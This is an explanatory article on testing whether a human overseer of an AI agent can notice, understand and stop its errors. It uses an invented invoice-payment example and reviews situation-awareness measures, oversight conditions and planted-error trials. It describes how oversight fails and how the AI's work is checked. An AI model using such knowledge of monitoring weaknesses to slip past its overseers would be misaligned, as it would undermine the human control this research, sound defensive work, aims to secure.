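# Testing whether a human is meaningfully in the loop of an AI system

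## What it means for a human to be in the loop

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system and step in when it goes wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using the system for a particular task. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and many company policies also rely on it.

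The overseer is the person an organisation assigns to monitor the system while it runs and intervene when needed. Appointing an overseer does not show that the person can do the job. One way to find out is to run a pilot study, a small trial before or early in deployment in which real or representative overseers work with the system while researchers measure whether the oversight works.

### The payments clerk

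In an invented example, a company uses an AI agent to process its suppliers' invoices. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, with little or no human input between steps. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and a delivery note, prepares the payment and places it in a queue. A clerk opens the queue, sees each payment's supplier name, amount and invoice number, and clicks "approve" or "reject". At four o'clock the company's software sends the approved payments to the bank, and after that nobody can recall them.

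On paper a human checks every payment, but the clerk can be present and still make no difference:

- The clerk misses a wrong payment. A fraudster has sent an invoice in the name of a regular supplier with a new bank account number, and the agent has copied the number. The clerk sees a familiar name and a plausible amount, and approves.
- The clerk does not know what the agent has already done. On Monday the agent paid this supplier a deposit. The payment now in the queue is for the full price, and only someone who knows about Monday can see that it is too high.
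- The clerk cannot stop the payment in time. A wrong payment enters the queue at 3:30 and the clerk approves it at 3:40. At 3:50 the clerk realises the mistake, but only the finance manager can withdraw an approved payment, and the manager takes 15 minutes to answer.

A pilot study therefore measures noticing, awareness and control.

Testers measure noticing by inserting known faults, called planted errors, into the system's work. Suppose that 20 of 400 payments in a trial carry a planted error. A clerk who identifies 14 of the 20 has a catch rate of 70 per cent. If the clerk corrects only 11 of them, a study that counts corrected errors would report 55 per cent instead. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects or interrupts. A clerk who rejects 19 of the 380 correct payments has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. A catch rate means little without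 this figure, since a clerk who rejects everything catches every error. Testers also need an unaided baseline, which is how well the same kind of person does the same task without the AI system. If clerks who match invoices by hand find 18 of the same 20 errors, working with the agent has made them worse at finding errors.

To test awareness, testers ask the clerk probe questions during the work, such as "Has the agent already paid this supplier anything this month?", and score the answers against the truth. For control, the important quantity is the time budget, which runs from the first detectable sign of a fault to the point at which harm can no longer be prevented. The late payment above had a time budget of 30 minutes, from 3:30 to 4:00, and the company needed 35.

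### In the loop and on the loop

People use "human in the loop" loosely for any arrangement with a person in it. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg used it more narrowly at a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, whose results appear in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025), *Challenges of Human Oversight*. A human in the loop approves the system's output, while a human on the loop monitors the system's decisions and can intervene. Suppose an AI agent prepares payments to suppliers, and no payment goes out until a clerk clicks to approve it. The clerk is in the loop. If the agent paid suppliers by itself while the clerk watched a running list with a pause button, the clerk would be on the loop.

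*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review by the US National Academies, uses "on the loop" more strictly. A person on the loop is not expected to catch errors before they happen, because the system works too fast or handles too much data. The person can only switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards. By this definition, a clerk who finds a wrong payment on Friday and changes the agent's rules is on the loop, although the money has gone. A fair test of that clerk would count how many more wrong payments go out before the change takes effect.

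Requiring a person to approve each action does not by itself make a system safer than one a person only monitors. A clerk who approves 400 payments a day, spending a few seconds on each, is in practice only monitoring them.

### Situation awareness

The standard account of what an overseer needs to know comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who defined situation awareness in 1988 and set out a fuller model in 1995. Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A clerk at level 1 sees that the account number on the invoice differs from last month's. At level 2, the clerk understands that a regular supplier's sudden change of account may indicate fraud. At level 3, the clerk foresees that the payment will leave at four o'clock and that next month's payment will go to the same account because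 the agent has saved the new number.

A person can reach one level without reaching the next. A clerk may read the new number aloud without understanding what it means, or may recognise the fraud and stop one payment without realising that the agent has changed the supplier's record.

The National Academies stress that people who oversee an AI system need to be aware of the system as well as the task, including the system's current status, whether its data are valid and what it will do next. In a team, this knowledge also has to reach the right person. If the purchasing department knows that the supplier has not changed banks but the clerk does not, the company still makes the payment.

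### Why automating the routine weakens the overseer

Before there was an agent, the clerk probably matched invoices by hand. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why losing that work matters. In the industrial process plants she wrote about, designers automated normal running and left abnormal conditions to a human operator. She argued that this takes away the practice and involvement the operator needs when conditions become abnormal.

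Part of the argument is about skill. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may be no better at manual control than an inexperienced one. After taking over, such an operator will find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used, and people develop working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. Yet operators usually have to take over because something is already wrong, and they then need more skill than average and a lighter workload.

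Involvement is separate from skill, because even a skilled operator needs time to learn the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly gets no such preparation and acts on minimal information.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Citing earlier research on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. She also saw a deeper difficulty, which is that designers install automatic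 control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its work. When a computer decides faster and uses more factors than a person can follow, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

This last difficulty applies only partly to the clerk, because the agent's advantage over the clerk is mostly speed. Anyone can compare a single payment with its purchase order, but the clerk won't have time to check each one if there are too many.

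The loss of practice affects the clerk too. After a year of approvals, the clerk may have forgotten which suppliers bill in instalments, and a newly hired clerk will never have learned. Bainbridge reported a similar worry at the time she wrote, that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A pilot study in the first month, with clerks who matched invoices by hand until the month before, may therefore make the arrangement look better than it will be three years later.

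*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that argues from known limits of memory, skill and attention, and it reports no experiment. It gives good reason to expect trouble but does not measure how much an office with an AI agent will have. It recommends that the system stop automatically where stopping is simple and causes little disruption, as the payments software could do for any invoice with a new account number. It also recommends that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. For the same reason, planted errors could change the trust that testers want to measure if they became a permanent part of live work, though they probably do little damage in a short trial.

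Later researchers named two effects of this kind. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people respond more slowly and less well after monitoring automation than after doing the task themselves. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. A clerk who approves the altered account number because the agent is usually right shows automation bias. A clerk who rejects it but then takes an hour to work out how to pay the supplier by hand shows the out-of-the-loop problem.

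Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that automation bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other work. If nothing bad follows for some time, this habit can become what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". People can also trust a system too little and override it when it is right.

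### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, so they base their account of effective oversight on what a person needs to reliably avert a risk. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met: some available action would avert the risk, and the overseer can carry out that action, knows that it is needed and wants to take it.

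*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only observe lacks it, as does someone who has only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The clerk's "reject" button would be a pseudo-option if the agent could resubmit a rejected payment and have it paid without approval. Unattractive options still count, so a clerk who can halt the whole day's payments has causal power even if doing so would anger every supplier.

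*Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The overseer can be unsure or even ignorant about some points, as long as the gaps do not hinder them in reducing the risk.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a monotonous job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.

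*Fitting intentions* means the overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. A clerk working with the fraudster fails this condition. A more ordinary example would be a clerk whose bonus depends on how many invoices they clear each day.

On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. So a clerk whose screen never showed the account number was not morally responsible for preventing that payment, regardless of the company's procedures. Gaube and colleagues warn of this result, in which an organisation gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it.

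The conditions come from conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues leave them vague on purpose. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and different settings need different amounts of it. They do not try to settle how much is enough, which anyone certifying oversight would have to do. The Dagstuhl report by Langer and colleagues takes up the same four conditions, although its summary of one talk lists three, combining "control and power". Several people worked on both documents, so the seminar's agreement is a sign that the idea has caught on, not independent confirmation of it.

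### Monitoring and intervention

Gaube and colleagues turn the conditions into a process. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes, and the effects of the intervention inform further monitoring. Gaube and colleagues link monitoring to epistemic access, and intervention to causal influence and control.

Monitoring can break down at three points. The information may not be available, as when the approval screen leaves out the account number. It may be available but go undetected, for instance because it is in small grey type below the total. Or the clerk may detect it but misinterpret it, for instance by mistaking the new number for a routine change of bank. A wrong approval looks the same in all three cases, but one calls for a different screen and another for training, so a useful pilot study has to show which occurred. Gaube and colleagues treat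 monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which the overseer gathers evidence until there is enough to act on. A clerk who needs little evidence to reject a payment will tend to catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

To intervene, the clerk must be capable of it and the intervention must be feasible. Capability requires the authority and skill to act, a correct picture of the situation and the willingness to act on it. Feasibility depends on the effort, cost and risk of the intervention itself. A clerk with the authority to halt all payments may still hesitate, because halting them would make 399 correct payments late.

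The aims of oversight also vary in ambition. Gaube and colleagues distinguish *handover*, where a human takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits; *error detection*, where the human spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them; and *synergy*, where human and system together do better than either would alone. Only synergy requires this improvement over both, so researchers have to decide before a trial which aim they are testing.

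### What a trial can test

A pilot study can reach some of the four conditions much more easily than others.

| Condition | What a pilot study can observe | What depends on the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Catch rate, false-alarm rate, answers to probe questions | Whether the screen in daily use shows what the trial screen showed; whether new clerks get the same training |
| Causal power | Whether a stop works, and whether the clerk completes it within the time budget | Whether the clerk keeps the authority to stop payments alone |
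| Self-control | Whether performance falls during a long, uneventful shift | Staffing, workload and breaks |
| Fitting intentions | Very little, because people in a trial usually know that someone is watching | Pay, targets and conflicts of interest |

Fitting intentions are the hardest to test because a trial may lack everyday incentives. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override may let wrong outputs pass when they think they could not justify the override. A clerk who rejects payments in a trial without such reports may reject fewer once reports are required. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, but designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

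The other three conditions also depend on surroundings that a company can change after the trial. A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar considers training, design and organisational conditions necessary for effective oversight, but not oversight themselves. If the clerk passes a trial with 400 payments a day and the company then raises the load to 800, it has changed what it tested.

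## Measuring what the overseer knows

A clerk who approves a correct payment may have checked it or clicked without looking. The company's records look the same either way, so testers have to measure what the clerk knew separately from what the clerk did. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews covering more than 477 studies, lists 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. They fall into four groups: probe questions, self-ratings, ratings by an observer, and physiological measures such as eye tracking.

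### Freezing the task

The most thoroughly studied tool is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. Testers run the task in a simulator, pause it at a moment the operator cannot predict, hide the displays and ask the operator questions about the state of the task. Then they resume the task. They score the answers against the simulator's record or against the answers of experts who had full knowledge of the situation.

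Testers do most of the work before the first freeze. In a goal-directed task analysis, they interview experienced people about their goals, the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision requires. One of the payments clerk's goals is to pay only what the company owes. To do that, the clerk has to see the price on the order and any earlier payments (level 1), work out what is still owed (level 2) and foresee what the agent will pay next (level 3). Testers can turn each of these into a question.

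*Measuring Situation Awareness* summarises the published protocols, in which each participant first gets three to five practice runs. Each scenario then has at least two or three freezes. The first comes no earlier than three minutes into a run, and later ones follow at random intervals of three to six minutes. A freeze lasts at most two minutes and contains about 10 to 15 questions covering all three levels. The random timing stops people from preparing, and the displays are hidden so that they can't look up the answers.

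Testers should report a score for each level or question rather than one total. In an experiment by Endsley, described in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023), people monitoring a fully automated system had lower level 2 awareness than people who worked with partial automation or none. A total score could have hidden this loss of understanding, which is an example of the out-of-the-loop problem.

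SAGAT has several weaknesses. It relies on memory, so a long list of questions starts to test what people can still recall. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) used only six questions per level for this reason. It acknowledges that offering only two choices per question probably made the measure noisier. Someone who guesses on six such questions will get at least five right about 11 per cent of the time. The scoring is objective, but experts choose the questions, and if they choose poorly, the scores precisely measure things that do not matter. SAGAT also requires freezing the task to ask the questions, which is impossible with a real aircraft in flight.

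### Asking while the task runs

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which the psychologist F. T. Durso and colleagues introduced in 1995, leaves the task running and the displays visible. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting, accepts the question when the workload allows, and then answers it. Testers record whether each answer is correct and how long correct answers take.

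Response time matters because people can look things up. Suppose three clerks are asked, "Has the agent already paid this supplier anything this month?" One remembers Monday's deposit and answers in two seconds. Another has forgotten it but knows where to find the payment history, and takes ten. The third opens several wrong screens before finding it and takes forty. All three answer correctly, but the third could not have found the answer in time for an urgent decision.

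SPAM suits work that cannot stop, but answering its questions is an extra task. Its scores correlate with workload, so a slow answer may mean the operator is busy rather than unaware. Operators can also put off a question until things are quiet, so SPAM tends to miss the moments when awareness is most likely to fail. Testers can partly correct for this by recording how long the operator takes to accept each question.

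### Asking for a self-rating

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor developed for the design of aircrew systems, is much cheaper. After the task, people rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had to give. The score is

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

Each part is rated once from 1 to 7, so the best possible score is 7 − (1 − 7) = 13 and the worst is 1 − (7 − 1) = −5. A clerk who rates understanding 6, demand 2 and supply 5 scores 9. If the next day is busier and demand rises to 6, the score drops to 5, even though the clerk still rates understanding 6.

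The usual criticism of SART is that it largely measures mental workload. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), a study of people who assist automated vehicles remotely, SART scores fell as a second task increased the participants' workload. Participants may have known less when they were busier, but demand is part of the SART formula, so their scores could have fallen even if they knew just as much.

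People also cannot report what they failed to notice. A clerk who never saw the changed account number has no reason to rate their understanding as poor. The result of the task can also affect the rating, since people who did well tend to rate their awareness higher. *Will You Be Aware?* (2025) tested 30 people using augmented reality and found that SART correlated at only 0.26 with the researchers' classification of who had been aware, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the researchers counted people as aware only if they answered questions at all three levels correctly, the correlation was no longer significant. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis likewise found that most studies reported no significant correlation between SART and probe questions.

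Self-ratings measure how confident people are, which is useful to compare with their probe scores. A clerk who answers half the questions wrong but reports excellent understanding is a bigger problem for the company than one who gets the same score but knows to ask for help. Testers can check for this directly by adding "How sure are you?" to each probe question.

### Watching the person

In observer ratings, a trained expert watches the overseer work and scores their behaviour on a fixed scale, without asking them anything. Researchers have used these ratings mostly in healthcare, where teams talk and move around. Even there, observers often agree less about situation awareness than about skills such as communication, probably because they cannot see awareness directly. Observers have very little to rate when the overseer is a clerk who sits silently and clicks.

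An eye tracker continuously records where a person looks, for how long and in what order, without interrupting them. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that how often and how long people look at relevant areas correlates with direct measures of awareness in some studies, but only four of the ten studies that compared gaze with SAGAT or a variant of it found any significant correlation. The reviews disagree about pupil size. Gaze can also measure only level 1 awareness, and it is better evidence that someone missed a fact than that someone understood it. If the clerk's eyes never went near the account number, the clerk almost certainly did not read it, but if they rested on it for a second, the clerk may have read it, understood it or been thinking about something else.

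Heart rate and brain activity could in principle help measure the higher levels, but they also respond to workload and stress. Three studies of electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, all found positive correlations with probe scores, but three is a small number of studies. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), including Endsley, set out to test the validity of EEG with 29 participants and of an optical method that tracks blood oxygen in the brain with 24. They wanted an alternative to SAGAT because its freezes limit its use in real settings. The evidence on overseers of AI systems already includes one discouraging result, from a 2026 coding study in which gaze and heart measures did not identify the defects that people missed.

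### Six questions for the payments clerk

Suppose the company has improved the clerk's screen, which now shows bank accounts, past payments and any change the agent makes to a supplier's record. The company has a €10,000 order with a regular supplier, and the agent paid a €2,000 deposit on Monday. On Thursday an invoice arrives for the full €10,000, with a new bank account that nobody has confirmed. The agent saves the new account in the supplier's record and queues the payment. At 3:30, before the clerk has decided whether to approve it, the testers freeze the task and blank the screen. As before, approved payments leave at 4:00 and the finance manager needs 15 minutes to withdraw one.

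| No. | Level | Probe question | Answer that scores one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perceiving | Is the bank account on this invoice the one the company used last time? | No |
| 2 | Perceiving | How much has the company already paid towards this order? | €2,000 |
| 3 | Understanding | Which payment in the queue, if any, most needs a call to the supplier, and why? | This one, because nobody has confirmed the new account; no point without the reason |
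| 4 | Understanding | How much does the company still owe on this order? | €8,000 |
| 5 | Projecting | If nobody changes anything, which account will next month's payment to this supplier go to? | The new one |
| 6 | Projecting | If you approve this payment, what is the latest time you could ask the manager to withdraw it? | 3:45 |

Wrong answers and "don't know" score zero, and the testers report a separate score out of two for each level. They should ask question 3 first, because the clerk would learn from question 1 what to worry about. They should ask question 4 before question 2 for the same reason.

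One clerk answers questions 1, 2 and 4 correctly but mistakes the new account for a routine change of bank, expects next month's payment to go to the old account, and believes the manager can withdraw a payment until four o'clock. This clerk scores 2, 1 and 0. A second clerk scores 2, 2 and 2. Both reject today's payment, the first because the amount is too high and the second because of both the amount and the new account, so their catch rates are identical. But next month the agent will send the supplier's money to the fraudster unless someone has restored the old account number, and only the second clerk has a reason to do that.

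The scores can also help the company decide what to fix. The first clerk can read the screen but needs to learn how the agent uses supplier records. If most clerks failed question 1, the company should check the screen for problems first.

Six questions at one freeze are too few to judge an individual, since a clerk can only score 0, 50 or 100 per cent on each level. Twenty clerks with three comparable freezes each would give 60 answers to each question, enough to see which facts clerks tend to miss. The testers should draw on a larger pool of questions and ask many of them about ordinary payments. Otherwise the clerks will soon learn that a question about an account means something is wrong with it.

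### How well the measures perform

The main evidence on SAGAT and SPAM comes from Endsley's 2021 review and meta-analysis. She assessed sensitivity by counting how often each measure detected a difference that theory predicted, such as one between two display designs. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that SAGAT did so in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that used it as intended. Some of the others asked questions only at the end or merged all the answers into one score. SPAM's figure was 64 per cent.

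She also looked at whether the questions disturbed the work. None of the 11 studies that examined SAGAT's effect on performance or workload found any harm, but six of 15 such studies of SPAM did. People have to answer SPAM questions while still separating aircraft or checking payments. SAGAT's freezes seem more disruptive because they stop the task completely, but they leave people with nothing else to do while they answer.

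The third question was whether people with higher scores perform better. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) replied to the review in detail in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*. They pointed out that Endsley gave a paper full marks if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was statistically significant, so a paper with one significant correlation out of ten got the same mark as a paper with ten out of ten. To estimate the size of the relationship, she then averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so.

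Bakdash and colleagues showed that a paper can easily pass such a test. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, each correlation measured in 24 people has a 41 per cent chance of being significant. The chance that at least one of three is significant is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79 per cent. They then reanalysed 38 of the papers, including all 241 reported correlations, 124 of which Endsley's filter would have discarded. The average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 papers mentioned a total of 139 further results without giving the figures, often noting only that they were not significant.

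A meta-analysis by Bakdash and colleagues (2021) covered 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between measured situation awareness and performance, with a plausible range for individual effects from −0.15 to 0.60. An average correlation of that size means that measured awareness explains about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the association with task performance as moderate and positive. Researchers often call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate, so this result may be closer to the 2021 average than the wording suggests.

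The critique weakens the claim that SAGAT predicts performance well more than the claim that it measures what people know, although Bakdash and colleagues note that Endsley's sensitivity figures depend on a similar way of counting. They also object that finding no significant harm in small studies does not show that freezes are harmless. *Measuring Situation Awareness* still recommends SAGAT as current best practice, while acknowledging that the favourable evidence comes from reviews by its inventor. Those reviews do summarise more than 200 studies by many researchers. The evidence on whether SAGAT gives consistent scores is limited and mixed.

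SAGAT is the best-supported way to measure what the overseer knows in a pilot study of human oversight. But a correlation of 0.26 is far too weak for a good SAGAT score to show that the overseer will stop a bad payment.

### What test organisations recommend

Military testers have faced a similar problem for years, because new equipment is often required to maintain or improve the operator's situation awareness. In the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association, Green, Armstrong and Mantua of the US Institute for Defense Analyses made recommendations for operational testing, the final trial under realistic conditions before a system goes into use. They found that testers measured awareness inconsistently and relied mostly on surveys, which the researchers consider inadequate for current systems.

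Their advice depends on the system's purpose. If a system might affect awareness but isn't meant to improve it, an established self-rating may be enough. If it is meant to improve awareness, testers should use objective measures tailored to the operator's job and compare the new system with the old one. Probe questions interrupt realistic operations, so the advice is to ask them in a simulator or in a separate exercise lasting less than a day, where testers control the events and know the right answers. Oversight of an AI agent seems to call for the more demanding approach, since the company relies on the clerk's awareness to catch the agent's mistakes. The comparison would be with clerks who match invoices by hand.

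Green and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no extra questions. Soldiers already have to report certain essential facts to their commanders, and testers could score those reports for completeness, accuracy and speed. The researchers stress that nobody has validated this yet. In the payments office, testers could score the note a clerk leaves for the next shift in the same way. If the day had eight unusual payments and the note mentions only five, one of them incorrectly, the clerk may have missed or misunderstood some of them, but may also have written the note in a hurry.

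For army helicopters, *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) recommends testing with a range of realistic scenarios, including difficult and unusual ones, and combining several complementary measures. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, which gives the newest advice, recommends that testers follow the SAGAT protocol closely, document any departure from it and publish the questions they used. Readers can learn very little from a company's report of "90 per cent situation awareness" if they can't see the questions.

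### When the work belongs to an AI agent

Green and colleagues expect automation and AI to make situation awareness both harder to measure and more important. The methods above come largely from work such as flying and air traffic control, where the situation changes by the minute and a simulator can provide an exact record of it. An AI agent's work may not change at that pace, and there may be no exact record to check the overseer's answers against.

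Freezing the task every three to six minutes makes sense in a simulated flight, but an agent's work may stretch over hours or days, and a clerk may look at its queue four times a day. Testers could instead freeze the task at random moments in the periods after the agent has done something consequential, such as changing a supplier's record. They also have to stop the agent during the questions, or the clerk will return to a different situation from the one the answers describe.

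Even in a long task, a clerk doesn't need to remember every deposit of the past month if the payment history is one click away. A clerk who sensibly relies on that history would score badly on question 2 with the screen hidden. It would be fairer to ask that question as in SPAM, with the screen visible, and check whether the clerk finds the answer quickly enough to act within the time budget. Testers should ask question 3 with the screen hidden, because the clerk has to notice the suspicious payment without a prompt.

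The truth may also be hard to establish. The agent's log can show that it changed an account number, but not whether the supplier changed banks. Testers cannot score the clerk's answers against the agent's summary, because the summary may contain the mistake the clerk is supposed to find. In a pilot study, testers can avoid this problem by inventing the suppliers, invoices and bank accounts, but in live work they may not learn the truth until a supplier complains weeks later.

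Level 3 questions are harder still, because an agent may act differently each time it faces the same situation. Testers could copy the frozen state and let the agent continue from it ten times in a closed test environment. If it pays the new account in nine of the ten runs, they can reasonably treat "the new account" as the correct answer. If it does so in five, the best answer is that nobody can tell, and the testers should accept that answer or drop the question.

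In 1995 the researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods objected that stopping a simulation to ask questions about it may disturb the awareness being measured, because the questions hint at what is relevant. This is a serious problem for the payments clerk test, because a clerk who has just heard question 1 will probably look at account numbers for the rest of the afternoon, and any later catch rate will be too high. The studies that found no harm from SAGAT do not rule this out, because the concern is that the questions improve performance.

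Mixing in questions about irrelevant details helps a little. Asking everything at the end would avoid the hints, but it would depart from SAGAT's intended use. A better check is to give a second group of clerks the same work, with the same planted errors, and ask them no questions. If the questioned group catches 80 per cent of the errors and the other group 60 per cent, the questions have probably changed the clerks' behaviour, and the lower figure is the better estimate of what clerks catch on an ordinary day.

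### Knowing and intervening

A clerk could answer all six questions correctly and still approve the fraudulent payment, because knowledge is only one of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Conversely, a clerk who rejects every invoice with a new account number will stop the fraud without understanding anything about it.

On this view, a pilot study might as well skip the probe questions and count the wrong payments that get through. Bakdash's meta-analysis lends the objection some support, concluding that improving situation awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. A new screen could raise probe scores by 20 points and leave the number of wrong payments unchanged.

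Green and colleagues defend measuring awareness by pointing out that its link with performance is one of probability. Good awareness makes a good decision more likely without guaranteeing it, so testers should not infer awareness from performance alone. The defence has a weakness, which is that almost any correlation above zero would fit it. For a pilot study there is a more practical argument. Performance figures show how often oversight failed, and a company that wants to repair it also needs to know why. That requires both measurements on the same event:

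| | Stopped the wrong payment in time | Did not stop it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Knew what was wrong | Oversight worked as intended | Check authority, time budget, workload and incentives |
| Did not know what was wrong | Luck, or a blanket rule that may also block correct payments | Check the screen, training and workload |

Suppose clerks let 20 wrong payments through in a trial. More training in spotting fraud would be a waste of money if they knew what was wrong in 15 of those cases, and a faster stop button would be a waste of money if they knew in only two.

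To fill in such a table, the testers should question the clerk just after he or she decides on a payment and before learning whether the decision was right. Asking earlier could prompt the clerk to catch the error, and asking after the outcome is known could let hindsight affect the answers. Some clerks will realise their mistake while answering. The testers should record this but keep the original decision as the result, because nobody would ask these questions during ordinary work.

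## Measuring whether errors are noticed

Before testers can count the wrong payments a clerk catches, they have to know which payments are wrong. Ordinary records don't show this, because an error that everyone missed looks like a correct payment. If testers plant errors themselves, they know in advance where those errors are.

### Planting errors

Testers first list faults that would do real harm if they got through. The agent's past mistakes and frauds against other companies are good sources. A misspelt street name is easy to plant, but a clerk who catches it doesn't prevent a financial loss.

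The list should include things the agent left out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses AI-drafted legal documents, separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a missing binding precedent. A lawyer can look up a citation, but nothing in the draft shows that a precedent is missing, so finding it means redoing the research. In the payments office, an altered account number is an error of commission, while an overlooked €500 credit note is an error of omission, which the clerk will find only by searching the supplier's file.

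*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether these were wrong statements or omissions, so people do not necessarily find omissions harder to notice. Testers should still report the two separately, since a new screen could help reviewers catch one and not the other.

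An experienced colleague with unlimited time and the same screen should be able to find every planted error. If they can't, the company should change the screen before it tests any clerks. The testers also have to check the supposedly correct payments. Otherwise they will record a false alarm when a clerk spots a real error that they missed.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 100 sets of mammograms into an urban hospital's normal breast cancer screening work over nine months. Fifty showed cancers that biopsies had confirmed, in some cases not until a year or two after the mammogram. The other 50 came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two more years. The researchers gave each case a fictitious name and history, and kept it out of the official records. A radiologist learned that a case was a test only when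 trying to file a final abnormal report. All 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case before that point. Testers in a payments office would similarly have to invent convincing supplier files, and make sure that no planted payment could reach the bank even if the clerk approved it.

For each planted error, the testers should record four things:

- detection, meaning whether the clerk rejected or flagged the payment
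- diagnosis, meaning whether the clerk could say what was wrong with it
- correction, meaning whether the clerk put it right, including any supplier record the agent had changed
- delay, meaning how long this took from the first visible sign of the fault

Suppose a clerk flags 14 of 20 planted errors, gives the right reason for 12, and corrects 11, including 9 before the payments go out. The company could truthfully report a success rate of 70, 60, 55 or 45 per cent, so readers need to know which measure it used.

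Diagnosis matters because a clerk can catch errors by luck. A clerk who rejects 40 per cent of payments at random will also reject about 40 per cent of the faulty ones. Average delay leaves out the errors nobody finds. If a clerk finds five of 20 errors within a minute each and misses the rest, the average delay is at most one minute. It is less misleading to report the share of all planted errors that the clerk corrected within the time budget.

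Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a similar test in which overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers assess whether they detect problems, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs. Langer and colleagues warn that such tests are expensive, and that some errors have no agreed truth to score against. Their main example is fairness, which has several definitions that cannot all hold at once. A tester must therefore choose a definition of fairness before planting an unfair decision, a step that isn't needed when planting a wrong amount.

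In a debriefing after the last session, the testers show the clerk every planted error and ask which ones the clerk noticed but let pass, and why. They should also ask which payments looked planted. If the clerk guessed most of them correctly, perhaps because the invented invoices all had the same layout, the catch rate is probably higher than it would be for real errors.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

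A clerk who approves every payment without looking can have higher overall accuracy than one who catches most of the agent's errors. Suppose the agent gets 1 per cent of payments wrong. The clerk who approves everything makes the right decision 99 per cent of the time. A clerk who catches 70 per cent of the errors but wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the correct payments is right only 89.8 per cent of the time.

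Testers need to measure how often the overseer is right when the AI is right, and how often the overseer is right when the AI is wrong. For a clerk who approves or rejects payments, the first figure is 100 per cent minus the false-alarm rate, and the second is the catch rate. Overall accuracy is an average of the two, weighted by how often the AI is right, so it barely reflects the catch rate when the AI is reliable.

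Overall accuracy can rise even when a clerk gets worse at finding errors. In the trial of 400 payments, clerks who matched invoices by hand found 18 of the 20 errors. Suppose they also queried 38 of the 380 correct payments, which makes them right 90 per cent of the time. The clerk working with the agent found 14 errors but rejected 19 correct payments, and was right almost 94 per cent of the time.

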